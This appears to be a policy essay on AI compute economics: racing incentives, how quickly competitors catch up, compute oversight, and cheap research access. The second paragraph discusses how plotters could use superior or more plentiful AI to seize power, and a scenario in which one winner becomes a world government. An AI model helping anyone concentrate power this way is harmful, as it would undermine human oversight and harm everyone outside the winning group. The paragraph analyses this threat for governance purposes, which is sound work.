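Companies have a reason to race if being first brings a reward, even if no one can stay ahead. If cheaper imitations soon follow every new model, the reward is a few months of high prices, which would justify less risk than a lasting lead. A company that expects automated research to make a small lead permanent has a much stronger temptation to take risks.

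Cheap access to last year's AI capabilities offers little protection against a seizure of power. The plotters would need AI that was much better than their opponents' AI, or far more of it, for as long as the attempt took. Forethought's scenario of a winner that becomes a world government depends on fast, sustained and concentrated progress, so it would fail if competitors soon caught up. The present lag of a few months would probably be too short at today's pace, but it might be long enough if research were moving ten times as fast. Quantity could also matter even if the models were equally good, since two developers with 80% of the world's compute would have four times as much as everyone else combined.

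Supervising a few owners of computing power is most useful against dangers that appear first at the frontier. It can delay the spread of a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computers, only until other developers catch up. Anthropic relied on that delay when it held back Claude Mythos. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best public models by only two to six months, and securing the world's computer systems could take years.

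Falling costs greatly help efforts to spread computing power if the aim is to let more people use AI or study how it fails. A university can study models close to last year's frontier with only a few chips. Influencing what companies build next is harder to do cheaply, because it requires experiments at the frontier.
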